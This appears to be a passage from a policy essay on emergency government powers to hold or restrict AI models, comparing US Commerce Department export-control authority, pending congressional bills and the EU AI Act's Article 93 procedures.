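Microsoft, like Anthropic, went further than the government concerned had clearly told it to. Companies usually do too much when the penalties for doing too little are large and the penalties for overreacting are small. If A ordered its cloud companies to suspend service to one of B's laboratories, they might well lock out the laboratory's suppliers and universities too, and B would blame A for all of it.

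The reversal was quick because an Indian court could hear the complaint and Microsoft has a large business in India to protect. It did not depend on any new fact about Nayara. The EU had acted because of who owned the refinery and its part in the Russian oil trade, so there was no open question to investigate. The case is better evidence of how fast a provider can undo a suspension than of how a suspicion gets resolved.

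### What emergency powers ask the government to prove

Lutnick relied on two existing powers. A 2018 statute allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate rule lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department decides which risks are unacceptable, and it does not have to show that the company has broken any rule.

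It is doubtful that these powers cover the use of a model over the internet, where the user receives answers but never the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published three opinions saying that remote use of software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to change this. It also finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but wants Congress to replace it with a proper procedure.

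As of early December 2026, none of the three main proposals before Congress has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers by requiring them to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would have to argue that the model itself was dangerous, rather than just show that it broke a standard.

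The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could start checking a report like Amazon's on the day it arrived, which might make a hold shorter or unnecessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal shortly before the June order, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

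Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission can demand that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce its risks if the Commission's evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer test even though these measures are harsher. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

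For applications built on AI, national authorities must investigate and then give the company up to 15 working days to correct a fault before they impose provisional restrictions. That period can last three weeks, longer than the entire American hold. The procedure would have protected Anthropic's customers much better than Lutnick's letter did, but it would have been far too slow if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared.

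The European law also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military purposes, so the Commission cannot use it to stop a secret government training run. The SAFE AI draft comes closer to providing that power, because it would let the American government require limits on how fast a company's models gain new abilities. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
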